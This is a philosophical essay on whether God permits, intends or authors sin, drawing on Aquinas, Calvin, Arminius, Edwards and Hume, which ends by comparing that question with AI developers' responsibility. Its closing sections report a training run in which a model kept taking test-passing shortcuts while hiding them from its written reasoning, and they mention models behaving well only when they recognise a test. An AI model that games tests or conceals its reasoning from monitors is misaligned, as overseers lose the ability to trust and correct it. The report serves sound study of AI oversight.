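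Some theologians said that God wills *that evil be done*, because it is good that evil should exist, although he does not will the evil itself. Aquinas answers that evil leads to good only accidentally. For example, the tyrants who persecuted the martyrs did not intend to display the martyrs' patience. But the question was what God wills, and God may well have intended the display even though the tyrants did not.

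In *Discussion of the Subject of Permission*, Arminius says that whoever permits an act must know about it, be able to prevent it, and have the right to permit it. The person permitted must be strong enough to do it and already inclined to. Permitting the act then means deciding to hold back whatever would have stopped that person. Arminius adds that God remains active when he permits something. On this account, while Cain attacks Abel, God keeps Cain alive and strong, sends no greater force against him, and leaves Abel within his reach.

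### Calvin's objection to bare permission

In *The Instrumentality of the Wicked Employed by God*, Calvin argues that theologians invented the distinction between what God wills and what he permits to protect God from blame, and that the Bible contradicts it. When robbers take Job's property, Job says the Lord has taken it. When God punishes King Ahab by sending a spirit to deceive him, Calvin thinks it would be ridiculous to say that God merely permits the deception, because a judge does not merely permit a sentence he has ordered his officers to carry out.

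Calvin argues against the view that God hardened Pharaoh only by letting him become hard. He points out that Exodus also says Pharaoh hardened his own heart. If "hardened" means only "let become hard", then Pharaoh too only let his heart become hard, and the stubbornness is not properly his. Someone could answer that the word has different senses in the two places, but they would need a reason for thinking so.

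Calvin called the distinction between willing something and permitting it frivolous. His opponents appealed to common sense, using the example of Jesus asking his disciples whether they would leave him too. He did not want them to go, but he permitted it. The example shows that will and permission can differ when someone leaves a choice to other people, but it doesn't refute Calvin, who believed that God had already decided what the disciples would choose.

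Calvin does not object to the word "permission", and he quotes with approval Augustine's remark that God permits evil "not unwillingly, but willingly". But he rejects bare permission, in which God watches from a tower to see what people will do and then responds.

### Secret decree and open command

In *Institutes Of The Christian Religion, Book 3*, Calvin reads the sentence in 1 Timothy that God wants all people to be saved as referring to all kinds of people. The sentence follows a request for prayers for kings and princes, who at the time seemed almost beyond hope, and Calvin takes it to mean that God has not excluded even them. This reading fits the context well, and it implies that God has no unfulfilled wish to save everyone.

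In Calvin's account, God decrees what his own law forbids. Calvin replies that people confuse God's will with his commands. King David's son Absalom slept with his father's concubines. God had announced this as a punishment for David's adultery, but he never told Absalom to do it. Absalom broke a command he knew, for reasons of his own, so he could not claim to have been obeying God. Later theologians in Calvin's tradition regularly distinguished God's secret decree, which settles what will happen, from his revealed command, which tells people what they ought to do.

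This is a good answer to Absalom, because people are bound by the instructions they have, not by plans nobody has told them about. It is a much weaker defense of God because, as Aquinas points out, a command is normally a sign that whoever gives it wants to be obeyed. A maker seems to be misleading someone if it gives a command while making sure the command will fail, or if it writes a specification for an AI model and then trains the model to break it.

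Calvin admits that God did not hope to soften Pharaoh by sending Moses to him again and again. He also says that God offers mercy to everyone who wants it, and that nobody wants it unless God enlightens him. He insists that this is not deceitful, because God really would pardon anyone who repented. The offer is true in that sense, but on Calvin's account God has decided to enlighten only a few people, so only those few can want what he offers.

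John's version makes God's commands easier to take seriously. If God antecedently wants Pharaoh to let the Israelites go, then the command accurately expresses what God wants, even though God has reasons not to make sure Pharaoh obeys.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to keep this advantage while leaving nothing outside God's plan. In his *Theodicy* (1710), God's antecedent will inclines towards every good in proportion to how good it is, and so towards saving everyone. These inclinations can't all be fulfilled together. God's consequent will, which is for the best possible world, results from combining them, much as a body pushed in several directions moves along a single path. God permits sin because that world contains some.

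Leibniz compares God to an officer who should not leave an important post in a time of danger, even to stop two soldiers from killing each other. The officer permits the fight because he would do something worse by preventing it. The comparison gives permission a clear meaning, but it works only if God has no better option. Leibniz believes this mainly because a perfectly good God would have chosen the best world. Someone still deciding whether the maker acted well can't assume that the maker is perfectly good.

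### Intending harm and foreseeing it

A commander who bombs a weapons factory may know that the explosion will kill people living nearby. Another commander bombs the same people in order to frighten their government into surrendering. Many people think the second does something worse, even if equal numbers die, because he intends the deaths and the first only foresees them. Catholic moral theologians usually say that someone may do what will cause a foreseen harm if:

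1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person aims at the good result and not at the harm.
3. The harm is not the means to the good result.
4. The good is important enough to justify the harm.

Many also require that there be no less harmful way to get the good.

Whether someone permits an outcome is a separate question from whether he intends it. A man who watches his rich uncle drown so that he can inherit does nothing to cause the death, but he intends it. When theologians say that God permits sin, they usually mean that he neither prevents it nor aims at it. God's ability to stop a sin does not prove that he aimed at it, just as the first commander's ability to spare the factory's neighbours does not prove that he bombed the factory to kill them. Calvin imagines a critic who makes this mistake, reasoning that because God could have prevented the evils he foresaw, he must have created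 people to do them.

Heath White, a philosopher who defends theological determinism, proposes that God intends only the good in the world he chooses and foresees and accepts the evils, as someone might buy a house for its garden while knowing that the cellar is damp. If he is right, even a God who determines every sin need not intend any of them.

The proposal that God wills the good in a world and only permits the evil works for evils that contribute nothing to the good. Someone can choose a house for its garden and merely put up with its damp cellar, because the garden doesn't depend on the cellar. The proposal is harder to apply when the good depends on the evil. Forgiveness requires an injury, so God cannot choose a world because people forgive each other in it and merely permit the injuries they forgive.

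A defender might answer that God does not use means, because he chooses the whole world in one act. Aquinas agreed that God wills ends and means in a single act, but thought that God still wills one thing for the sake of another. *God's Will And God's Love*, a modern restatement of Aquinas's view, gives the example that God wills food to exist for the sake of life. In the same way, a God who wanted persecution to bring out the martyrs' patience would will the persecution for the sake of the patience, even if he decided on both at once.

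Whether God intends sin therefore depends on why he permits it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals that differ on this point. John Hick thinks God placed imperfect people in a world of struggle and temptation because a character won through effort is especially valuable. This requires temptation more than sin, since people can grow stronger by resisting. The sins could therefore be side effects. Eleonore Stump thinks a world of sin and suffering is the one most likely to make people willing to accept God's help. If the sin itself helps make them willing, it looks more like a means. John of Damascus gives an even clearer example of sin as a means, in which God lets a man who is proud of his virtue fall into fornication so that the fall will humble him.

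Pharaoh's refusal also looks like a means, because God needed it to display his power through the plagues. Calvin might reply that God willed the refusal but not its wickedness. He says similarly that God justly willed the revolt that split David's kingdom, but not the treachery. But almost anyone could use this defence. As the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out, a commander who bombs civilians to spread terror could say that he needs them only to seem dead until the war is over. The defence is weaker still in Pharaoh's case, because the plagues were supposed to be a just punishment. A just punishment requires guilt, so God's plan depended on the refusal being wrong.

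### When preventing the evil would cost nothing

People who fail to prevent a crime can often say that they did not know about it, could not stop it, or would have put themselves in danger. God has none of these excuses. Arminius's conditions for permission, which include knowledge and the power to prevent, are much the same as the conditions for asking a bystander to explain why he did nothing. God therefore needs a reason for permitting a murder, and saying that he permitted it does not by itself defend him.

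Arminius's examples show how easily God could prevent an act. God stopped an Assyrian army by killing 185,000 soldiers, and Samson by taking away his strength. He kept the prophet Elijah safe from King Ahab by moving him out of reach. God can also change a person's mind. The soldiers at the crucifixion did not break Jesus's legs because he was already dead and they saw no point in it. Arminius thinks God knows which argument will persuade anyone in any situation, and that a person whom God persuades still acts freely. If so, God could have saved Abel by giving Cain one well-chosen argument, and Cain would still have acted freely.

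Arminius answers that God gave Cain reasons that should have stopped him, but not reasons that would. He says God does this partly to show disapproval and partly to leave wrongdoers with less excuse. Those are poor reasons for letting a man die. God could have shown his disapproval by changing Cain's mind, and then there would have been no murder to excuse.

God could also have let Cain choose murder but made the blow miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of free will reply that the sin lies in the choice, so it would exist even if the blow missed. That is true, but Abel would still be alive. Others reply that freedom would be a sham if evil choices never succeeded. This explains why God does not block every evil act, but not why he allowed this one, since he had blocked others without making freedom a sham. Peter van Inwagen argues that there may be no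 exact number of horrors that God needs to allow. If so, however many God allows, he could have prevented one more. This may explain why God had no special reason for allowing Abel's death, but we would still expect him to stop the worst cases first.

The distinction between permitting an act and causing it still matters when the maker could easily have prevented the act, provided that the creature's inclination is its own. Cain wants to kill Abel, and God does not stop him. But if God determines everything, he also gave Cain the inclination, like someone who pushes a stone and then does not stop it from rolling. Such a God can still claim that he did not intend the murder, but claiming that he only permitted it adds nothing to his defence.

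### Doing evil so that good may come

In the same letter where he compares God to a potter, Paul rejects the idea that people may do evil so that good may come of it. In *Helm's God and the Authorship of Sin* (2008), Peter Byrne uses this rule against Paul Helm, who thinks God ordains every detail of what happens. Byrne says that nobody may commit murder for the sake of a greater good, and that Helm's God has "planned, purposed, and necessitated" murders for that reason.

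Helm (2009) replies to Byrne's criticisms by describing God's relation to evil as "willing permission", which Helm does not regard as a straightforward kind of causation. If one event in the world causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third. Helm says this need not hold when God willingly permits the first event. God can permit a man's hatred, and permit the hatred to cause a murder, without causing the murder himself. Even if this clears God of causing sin, Byrne also says that God planned the murder and had a purpose for it. A person can plan a crime and leave every causal step to others. Since Helm's God ordains the hatred, the murder and the connection between them, it is hard to see how he could not have planned the murder.

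Helm also compares God to our genes. Antony Flew, an atheist whom Byrne was defending, believed that people can be responsible for acts their genes and upbringing determined. Helm asks why they should be any less responsible if God ordained those acts. Byrne answers that God, unlike a gene, has beliefs and intentions, and Helm says that nobody has shown why this matters. He may be right about the murderer's guilt, but the difference plainly matters to God's guilt, because only a being with intentions can be accused of doing evil for the sake of good.

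A determinist could also say that Paul's rule applies only to creatures, which is close to al-Ash'ari's view that God owes nobody a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some determinists instead reply that their rivals have the same problem, since the Molinist's God knowingly creates murderers and the open theist's God allows murders he could stop.

They are right that every view has to explain why God does not prevent murders. But Byrne's three accusations do not apply equally to all three views.

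| View | Did God plan on the murder? | Did God make it unavoidable? | Could God have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theological determinism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Molinism | Yes, by choosing a world he knew would contain it | No | Yes |
| Open theism | No, though he knew of the risk | No | Yes, at the latest when he saw it coming |

Whether God also had a purpose for the murder depends on what he wanted from it. A Molinist can say that God wanted some other good and accepted the murder as a side effect, but not if that good was redemption from the murder itself. A determinist can say the same, but must explain why a God who could have determined everyone to do right could not get the good without the murder. An open theist is in the best position, because if God did not know that Cain would kill Abel, he cannot have created Cain for that purpose. But once Cain raises his hand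 against Abel, God knows what is about to happen, and if he allows the murder for the sake of a good that only Abel's death could bring, he makes it part of his plan.

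## Whether the maker becomes the author of sin

In 1646 an assembly of mostly English Calvinist ministers completed the Westminster Confession, which many Presbyterian churches still use. They declared that God ordained whatever happens without being the author of sin, and that the sinfulness of an act comes only from the creature. They did not explain how God could ordain a sin without being its author. Whether anyone can explain it depends partly on what "author" means.

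### Five charges

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who call a God who determines everything the author of sin may mean any of these:

- God causes sin.
- God intends sin.
- God wants sin to happen.
- God has no standing to blame sinners.
- God does not love the people he damns.

These differ from the ordinary problem of evil, which asks whether God has a good enough reason for allowing evil. Someone can think the reason is good enough and still object to God's part in the evil. Suppose a fire chief pays a teenager to burn down an empty warehouse so that the town will buy a second fire engine, and the engine later saves twenty lives. Even if the town is better off, someone can still object that the chief turned a teenager into an arsonist.

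Whether God intends sin depends mostly on whether he needs it for some further purpose. On whether God wants sin, Edwards says that he hates each sin in itself but wants it to happen because the world as a whole is better with it. He adds that if every sin went against what God wanted overall, God would suffer infinite frustration trillions of times a day and would be the most miserable of all beings. An opponent can answer that God wants overall to leave people free, and that he can do so without wanting what they do with their freedom.

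On the charge about love, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a general who loves his son, a captain, but orders him to certain death to save a city. God might still love the people he damns if he had an equally strong reason. But the general does not make his son do anything wrong. A closer comparison is a general who arranges for his son to desert and then has him shot for it, and it is much harder to believe that this general loves his son.

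The charge that God lacks the standing to blame resembles the charge against a politician who denounces a protest after secretly helping to organise it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought such involvement may be enough to disqualify someone from blaming. In *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, Todd replies that involvement alone does not remove standing, which depends on whether the blamer is committed to the values the wrongdoer violated. He concludes that if compatibilism is true, even a God who determines people's sins can have the standing to blame them for those sins. Todd seems right about involvement, but it is hard to see how a God who wanted Pharaoh to refuse could be fully committed to Pharaoh's obeying.

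### Hume's dilemma

The charge that God causes sin is the oldest of the five. David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), put it in the mouth of an imaginary opponent. Hume thought that human choices follow from their causes as regularly as anything else in nature, and that people are still responsible for them. His opponent objects that the chain of causes must then go back to God, which leaves two possibilities:

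- Human acts are not criminal, because they come from so good a cause.
- Human acts are criminal, and God shares the guilt because he is their ultimate author.

The opponent compares God to a man who lights a trail of gunpowder leading to a mine and must answer for the damage, however long the trail was. A human might plead that he did not know what would happen or could not prevent it, but God cannot.

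Hume rejects the first possibility. Some philosophers say that every evil contributes to the good of the whole universe, but a man who has just been robbed is no less angry for hearing it. Someone in pain from gout would be irritated by a lecture on the excellence of the laws of nature. Hume thinks blame is likewise a natural response to people's character and conduct. This shows that people would go on blaming criminals, but not obviously that they would be right to. For Hume it is enough, because he thinks the distinction between virtue and vice rests on such feelings.

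Hume has no answer to the second possibility. He says that nobody has yet defended God's absolute decrees without making God the author of sin, and he recommends that philosophers return to studying ordinary life. He was critical of theology and probably did not mind leaving it with this problem.

His opponent also changes the charge. At first God is involved in "the same guilt" as human beings, but a few sentences later "the Deity, not man" is accountable. The example of the mine makes the change easy to miss, because gunpowder can't be guilty, so all the blame falls on the man who lit it.

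### The limp

Augustine and Aquinas thought that all evil is the lack of something that ought to be present, as blindness is the lack of sight in a creature that ought to see. This view offers one way to deny that God causes sin, because sinfulness would be a lack rather than a thing God could have made.

In New Advent's *Question 79. The external causes of sin*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas accepts that God causes every act, including sinful ones, because everything that exists depends on God. He compares a sinful act to a limp, in which a man's power to move produces the movement and his crooked leg makes it a limp. He says God similarly causes the act, while the human will causes what is wrong with it.

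The comparison clears God only if he did not make the leg crooked. If God determines everything, he also determined that the will would fall short. Calling the shortfall only a lack doesn't clear him, since a mechanic who leaves the brakes out of a car causes the crash by what he left out.

The philosopher Peter Furlong also thinks the defence is insufficient as it stands. In *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection* (2019), he suggests that determinists try a stronger version, in which a lack has no being at all, so nothing can cause it. This would clear God of causing the defect, but it would clear the sinner too. It would also mean that a jailer who starves a prisoner does not cause the prisoner's lack of food. Aquinas would not have agreed, because he says the absence of the sun causes darkness.

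Aquinas makes another argument for cases where God withholds help that would have prevented a sin. He says that if a ship sinks because nobody steered it, the pilot is the cause only if he was able to steer it and had a duty to. God is plainly able to help, so the question is whether he has a duty to. Aquinas answers that God withholds help in accordance with his wisdom and justice. That may be true, but it is a claim about what God owes his creatures, and the analogy of the limp doesn't support it.

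### One raid, three purposes

Calvin looked at purposes instead. In CCEL's *How God Works in the Hearts of Men*, he returns to the raid on Job's property and asks how the same deed can belong to God, Satan and the raiders without excusing Satan or making God guilty. He answers that each of them wanted something different:

| | What they wanted from the raid | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| God | To exercise Job's patience | Let Satan afflict Job and handed the raiders over to him |
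| Satan | To drive Job to despair | Goaded the raiders on |
| The raiders | Plunder | Killed Job's shepherds and took his animals |

This shows that God is not guilty of greed or of malice towards Job, but it leaves open whether he is guilty of something else. Similarly, the fire chief does not share the teenager's guilt but is hardly innocent. God may, for example, have wronged the shepherds, who died for a test of Job's patience in which they had no part.

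Calvin is more persuasive when he borrows a distinction from Augustine, who said that people are responsible for sinning but God decides what their sins lead to. A police officer who learns that a gang will rob some bank, and steers the gang towards one where nobody will get hurt, has not made anyone a robber. God could be innocent in the same way if the raiders were already determined to rob somebody. Calvin calls them "already depraved", but his defence still needs another explanation of how they became depraved.

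### The sun and the dark

Edwards asks his critics what they mean by "the author of sin." If they mean the one who commits it, he calls the charge blasphemy. If they mean one who could prevent a sin but does not, and who arranges events for good purposes so that the sin will certainly follow, he accepts that God is its author, though he dislikes the phrase. He adds that his opponents have the same problem, since even Whitby believed that God had abandoned the devils to a state in which they could do only evil.

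Edwards explains the difference using the sun. Its presence produces light and heat, and darkness and frost follow when it sets, but nobody concludes that the sun itself is dark and cold. In the same way, he argues, sin follows when God withdraws his influence, which gives no reason to think that anything in God is sinful.

That reply is fair to someone who thinks a cause must resemble its effects, but most people who accuse God do so because he knew what would happen and chose to withdraw. The sun doesn't choose, as Aquinas had already pointed out using much the same comparison. He says the sun is not to blame when a house is dark because someone has closed the shutters, but God withholds his grace "of His own accord". A nurse who switches off a patient's ventilator also only takes something away, and whether she has done wrong depends on whether she had the right to do it.

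Edwards argues that God has the right to decide which good and bad acts occur. Something has to settle this, and he thinks it better settled by infinite wisdom than by blind chance. He holds that a wise and good man who knew for certain that the world would be better with some evil in it could rightly prefer that world. But the man may not bring the evil about, because that decision belongs to God, who made, owns and governs the universe.

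This is the best part of Edwards's defence. People accept that a judge may lock someone up when a neighbour with the same evidence may not. But a judge's authority does not extend to arranging crimes, and making something does not always bring unlimited rights over it. Parents, for example, have no such rights over their children. The defence then rests on God's perfect wisdom, which ensures that his reasons are good. That answers the ordinary problem of evil, but the critic was asking whether some ways of using people are wrong even for good reasons.

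### Above the law, or beyond our understanding

A simpler defence is that no moral law applies to God. Cottrell (2025), in *Compatibilist Freedom in the Garden*, considers the objection that God is like an owner who lets a violent dog loose near an infant. He replies that the owner and the dog are both creatures, while God exists on a different level and answers only to himself. Al-Ash'ari argued much the same.

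If this is right, God cannot be guilty of anything. But it is then hard to say what believers mean when they call him good, since a being to whom no standard applies can't meet one. Edwards thought God deserves praise for always doing right, so he had good reason to look for a different answer. Cottrell adds that if God were morally responsible for what he makes, he would not be the God of the Bible. A critic could accept this and conclude that the God of the Bible did not determine what people do.

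Other believers say that God has reasons we are too limited to grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we can't tell what God is aiming at, he could as easily be much worse than he seems as much better. The appeal to hidden reasons is also mainly a reply to the problem of evil. To answer the charge that God is the author of sin, the hidden reason would have to show that it is permissible for him to involve himself in wrongdoing in this way, and not only that good comes of it.

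### How a good creature first went wrong

Most of these defences assume that bad wills already exist. God steers these wills, leaves them alone, or withholds light from people who have shut it out. None of this explains the first bad will, which belonged to a creature that God had made entirely good.

Edwards has particular trouble here because he thinks that everyone acts on the strongest motive and that God gave Adam only good inclinations. Adam would have needed a sinful inclination to make a sinful choice, and Edwards does not make clear where he could have got one. Clyde Holbrook, who edited Edwards's book on original sin, adds that Edwards cannot attribute the inclination to God's withdrawal of his higher gifts, because in Edwards's account God withdrew them only after Adam sinned.

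Kearney, in *Jonathan Edwards' Account of Adam's First Sin*, thinks Edwards did have an adequate explanation, which he pieces together partly from Edwards's notebooks:

1. God gave Adam "sufficient" grace, meaning an inclination to do right and a reason that his appetites did not control.
2. God did not give him "efficacious" grace, which would have carried him through every temptation.
3. The serpent pretended that it had learned to speak by eating the forbidden fruit, so Eve concluded that the fruit would raise her and Adam to the level of gods.
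4. Adam judged, wrongly, that eating it would be best for him, though his conscience still told him it was forbidden.

The theologian John Gerstner objected that if the first kind of grace did not keep Adam from falling, it was not sufficient. Kearney answers that people do not always act on their inclinations. For instance, Kearney may be inclined to laugh at a joke but not laugh because he is in a sour mood. The mood explains why he does not laugh, but nobody has said what kept Adam from acting on his inclination.

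The serpent's trick doesn't explain where Adam's bad inclination came from. If Adam made an honest mistake, he would have a good excuse. If he knew the act was wrong and did it anyway because he expected to gain from it, he already cared more about his own advantage than about obeying God, and Edwards still has to explain that inclination. C. Samuel Storms, another critic whom Kearney quotes, concludes that if the condition in which God created Adam made his sin necessary, God is morally responsible for it.

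Edwards asks why God did not create human beings with sin in their hearts. He answers that it was fitting for sin to come, and be seen to come, from the creature's imperfection, so that it would not appear to come from God. But on his view God made the creature imperfect and arranged its circumstances so that the sin would infallibly follow. This may make the sin look more like Adam's own, but God settled the outcome as firmly as if he had created Adam with sin in his heart.

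Cottrell's newer explanation is that Adam understood God's glory less well than the saints in heaven will, because he had not yet seen God's mercy to sinners. When Satan suggested that Adam could be like God, Adam's imagination made the idea attractive and produced a new desire. This may describe how a temptation grows, but something in Adam had to find the idea of taking God's place attractive. Temptation also can't explain Satan's fall, since nobody tempted him. Cottrell calls that fall a mystery, while maintaining that God caused it and remains innocent. James Anderson, whose theory of two levels of causation Cottrell adopts, likewise says that God's decree is enough to explain Adam's sin, but admits that he has few further answers.

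Edwards's opponents cannot explain the first sin either, as he pointed out using the same regress he had found in their account of freedom. Aquinas, in *Of The Causes Of Sin, In General*, looks for a starting point that is not yet evil. He says the will fails to consult the rule it should follow, and this is not wrong until the will acts, just as a carpenter does nothing wrong by leaving his ruler on the bench until he cuts without it. This explains how a sin could begin in a good creature, but not why this particular creature acted without consulting the rule.

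In *The Arbitrariness of the Primal Sin*, Timpe compares two current libertarian accounts of the devil's fall, one that locates freedom mainly in the will and one that locates it mainly in the intellect. He finds that both leave something about the fall arbitrary. The will-based account is Rogers's theory, in which Satan had two conflicting desires, one for justice and one for his own benefit.

So neither side can say why the first sinner sinned, but this is a bigger problem for the determinist. A libertarian already believes that some choices have no determining cause, so the explanation can end with the creature. A determinist believes that every choice has a determining cause, and since nothing in the first sinner or its surroundings was bad, the explanation has to end with God, who made both.

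### Whether one party's guilt reduces the other's

How guilty a person is depends on what that person knew, wanted and did, and finding a second culprit changes none of this. Edwards says, in the modernised version of his book, that when someone produces wickedness in another there are "two wickednesses, not one". Hume's opponent and Reid both assumed instead that if the maker is guilty, the creature must be less so. They would be right if each wrong came with a fixed amount of guilt to divide, as a debt can be divided. If the raiders and whoever sent them owe Job a thousand camels, then every camel one of them gives back is one the other need not.

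What a maker does can still excuse a creature, because of its effect on the creature. Suppose someone slips a drug into a man's drink, and it sends him into a rage in which he hits a waiter. The poisoner is guilty, and the man has an excuse because of what the drug did to him. He would have the same excuse if the drug had got into the bottle through a factory accident that was nobody's fault, so his excuse doesn't depend on blame passing to the poisoner.

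To apply this test to any creature, a judge can keep everything about the creature the same, imagine that its maker was innocent, and ask whether the creature is now more to blame. If Pharaoh had become just as stubborn through natural causes, Edwards would blame him as much as if God had hardened him, and a libertarian would excuse him in both cases if the causes left him no choice. Turner might blame him only in the natural case, but Turner's reason for excusing him in the other is that God planned the refusal, and that excuse would hold even if God had planned it for the best of reasons.

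The creature's guilt does not clear the maker either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if God wills a person's sinful decision, the decision and the sin are still that person's, and any fault in God must be a different one. This is correct. God's fault, if he has one, would be having made someone guilty, so the Westminster ministers could be right that the sinfulness comes only from the creature and still not have shown that God is innocent.

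In *Distributing responsibility*, Victor Tadros (2020) argues that decisions affecting what other people will be responsible for can be fair or unfair, and that giving people more resources may make up for an unfair share of responsibility. A creature whose maker set it up to do wrong can therefore admit that it is fully to blame and still complain that the maker wronged it. On this view, if God hardened Pharaoh's heart and Pharaoh was still guilty, God might owe him compensation, though in Exodus Pharaoh instead loses his firstborn son and his army.

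## How an AI model and its developers differ from a creature and God

Theologians disagreed about whether people such as Pharaoh and Peter could have chosen differently, but took it for granted that they were rational beings with wills. Pharaoh understood what Moses was asking, and Peter wept when he realised what he had done. An AI model may not be such a being. So anyone judging a model first has to ask whether it can deserve blame at all, or whether blaming it could at most be useful, as scolding a puppy can be.

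### Free will without responsibility

According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals, on the basis of states that work as beliefs and desires.
- It has different courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. For example, a committee member who raises her arm to vote yes would not have raised it without that intention.

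List tests whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent making choices. A thermostat fails because a simple mechanical account explains everything it does, and List thinks a chess computer fails too. People pass because nobody can explain their votes by tracking their neurons. A sufficiently complex AI system might pass for the same reason, though List does not try to say whether any current one does.

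List argues that even a computer running a deterministic program may have alternatives, depending on the level of description. A complete description of the chips' operations allows only one next step, but a description of the system's goals and information may leave several open. He thinks the second kind of description is the one that matters for agency.

Having alternatives in List's sense will not satisfy a libertarian about free will. Mele's Ernie presumably has them, because a description of his beliefs and desires leaves out the atoms Diana arranged. List rightly points out that courts do not ask whether defendants controlled everything that formed their characters, but courts do not normally try people whose characters somebody designed.

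List's test also seems to depend on what observers are able to explain. If researchers learned to explain a model's behaviour mechanically, the model might stop passing even though nothing in it had changed. List can reply that a successful explanation is only evidence that a system is an agent and doesn't make it one. But then the lack of any other workable explanation should count for little, since nobody can follow every molecule in a storm either, and a storm isn't an agent. It would be better evidence if explanations in terms of goals kept working in new situations.

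List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Language models are harder to classify, because they can discuss right and wrong at length but may only have learned what moral discussion looks like. One way to investigate is to change a morally important fact about a task, such as whether a stranger would get hurt, and see whether the model acts differently or only writes differently. If its actions never changed, the model would be a poor candidate for blame. If they did change, that would be some evidence of moral thought, though the model could also have learned the right behaviour by rote.

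### Whether only human beings can be blamed

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers.

Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* includes an argument that only humans have moral and legal agency, that rights belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection, and that computation alone probably cannot produce subjective experience. On this view, responsibility must stay with the developers, corporations and governments that create AI systems.

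The point about experience does not settle whether a model can be blamed. List treats consciousness and free will as separate, because a being that felt nothing could still weigh its options and act on its goals. But experience may still matter to blame, because people who blame someone usually want that person to feel guilty, and a system without experience cannot feel guilt.

People also disagree about whether any AI system has experiences. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Claude's developer, Anthropic, is open to the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Having either would not by itself make Claude blameworthy. A newborn, for example, can be wronged but cannot do wrong.

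The conclusion about developers does not depend on any of this. As with the hired killer, both parties can be guilty, so developers could be fully responsible for what they did whether or not the model is to blame. Insisting on their responsibility also has a practical benefit, because a company would otherwise be tempted to blame its product. But that doesn't show that the model is innocent.

### Intellect from the maker, will from the machine

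In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (The Conversation, 10 September 2024), Danks and Kirby propose dividing responsibility between the developers and the system, drawing on the medieval distinction between intellect and will. As they explain it, the intellect works out what it makes sense to do, and the will chooses among the remaining possibilities. On a rainy day, a person uses intellect to decide to take an umbrella and will to pick the red one over the blue one. They hold that a person is less responsible the more the intellect settles.

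They apply this to a self-driving taxi that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The developers supply the taxi's "intellect" by choosing how it learns and how it can respond. If the developers specified exactly how it should behave at crossings, they are responsible for the accident. But if the crossing had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something from its surroundings that the developers did not have in mind, its behaviour came mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible.

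Danks and Kirby admit that such a taxi almost certainly lacks abilities most philosophers require for responsibility, such as shaping its own values. They disagree with each other about what should follow if the taxi is responsible, including whether its company should be liable.

They are right to ask how much the developers settled. But their proposal counts as "will" almost anything the developers did not specify, and much of that is only error. A taxi that hits someone because strange paint confused its camera has not chosen to do so, any more than a driver who could not see through fog. The proposal could also reward carelessness. A company that studied many kinds of crossing and wrote rules for each would be responsible for what its taxi did there, while a company that did neither could blame the taxi.

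The division doesn't match the theological problem very well either. The monk at Hadrumetum complained that God had not given him a better will, and al-Ghazali held that God creates both the mind's judgment and the will that follows it. AI developers likewise use the same process to influence both what a model tends to do and what it can work out.

### How developers make a model

A large language model is the kind of system behind chatbots and most AI agents. Developers usually make one in roughly these steps:

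1. They collect an enormous amount of text and other data. They choose the sources and filters, but nobody can read it all.
2. They have the model predict the next piece of text, over and over. After each batch of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are often billions, to make its predictions more accurate. The developers choose the model's size and the method of adjustment, but do not set the numbers one by one.
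3. They train the model to imitate examples of good answers, which people or other models have written. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
4. They give the model tasks and score its attempts, usually with an automatic grader. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This is reinforcement learning. The developers choose the tasks and the grader, but the model may find ways of scoring well that they did not want.
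5. They test the model and decide whether to release it, and with what safeguards.

Developers therefore choose the conditions that form a model's dispositions more than the dispositions themselves. They have to measure the model to find out what they have made. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic said the results informed its decision to release the model under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4.

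Measurement can also show which stage of training produced a disposition. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* traces the safety behaviour of Gemini, Google's family of models, to supervised fine-tuning. The tests included moral dilemmas, and an automated rater judged how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it seemed aware that it was being tested. Test awareness matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

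Developers still have to guess about much of the rest, especially why training makes some traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that discussion of this question currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and offers a way to measure the pressures involved. A developer may therefore know that a trait has become more common without knowing why. Developers can still expect some kinds of trouble. For instance, they know that reinforcement learning tends to make models better at exploiting flaws in their instructions, even if they can't predict which flaw a model will find.

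### A penalty in the wrong place

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the model kept taking them.

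Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and was not part of any released model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during training, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

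Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the drop in the first run.

Unlike the God who hardened Pharaoh's heart, Google's developers made a model more secretive without meaning to, and found out when they analysed the run afterwards. They did not permit this in Arminius's sense either, because they did not know about it. The natural charge against such a maker is carelessness, which cannot apply to an all-knowing God.

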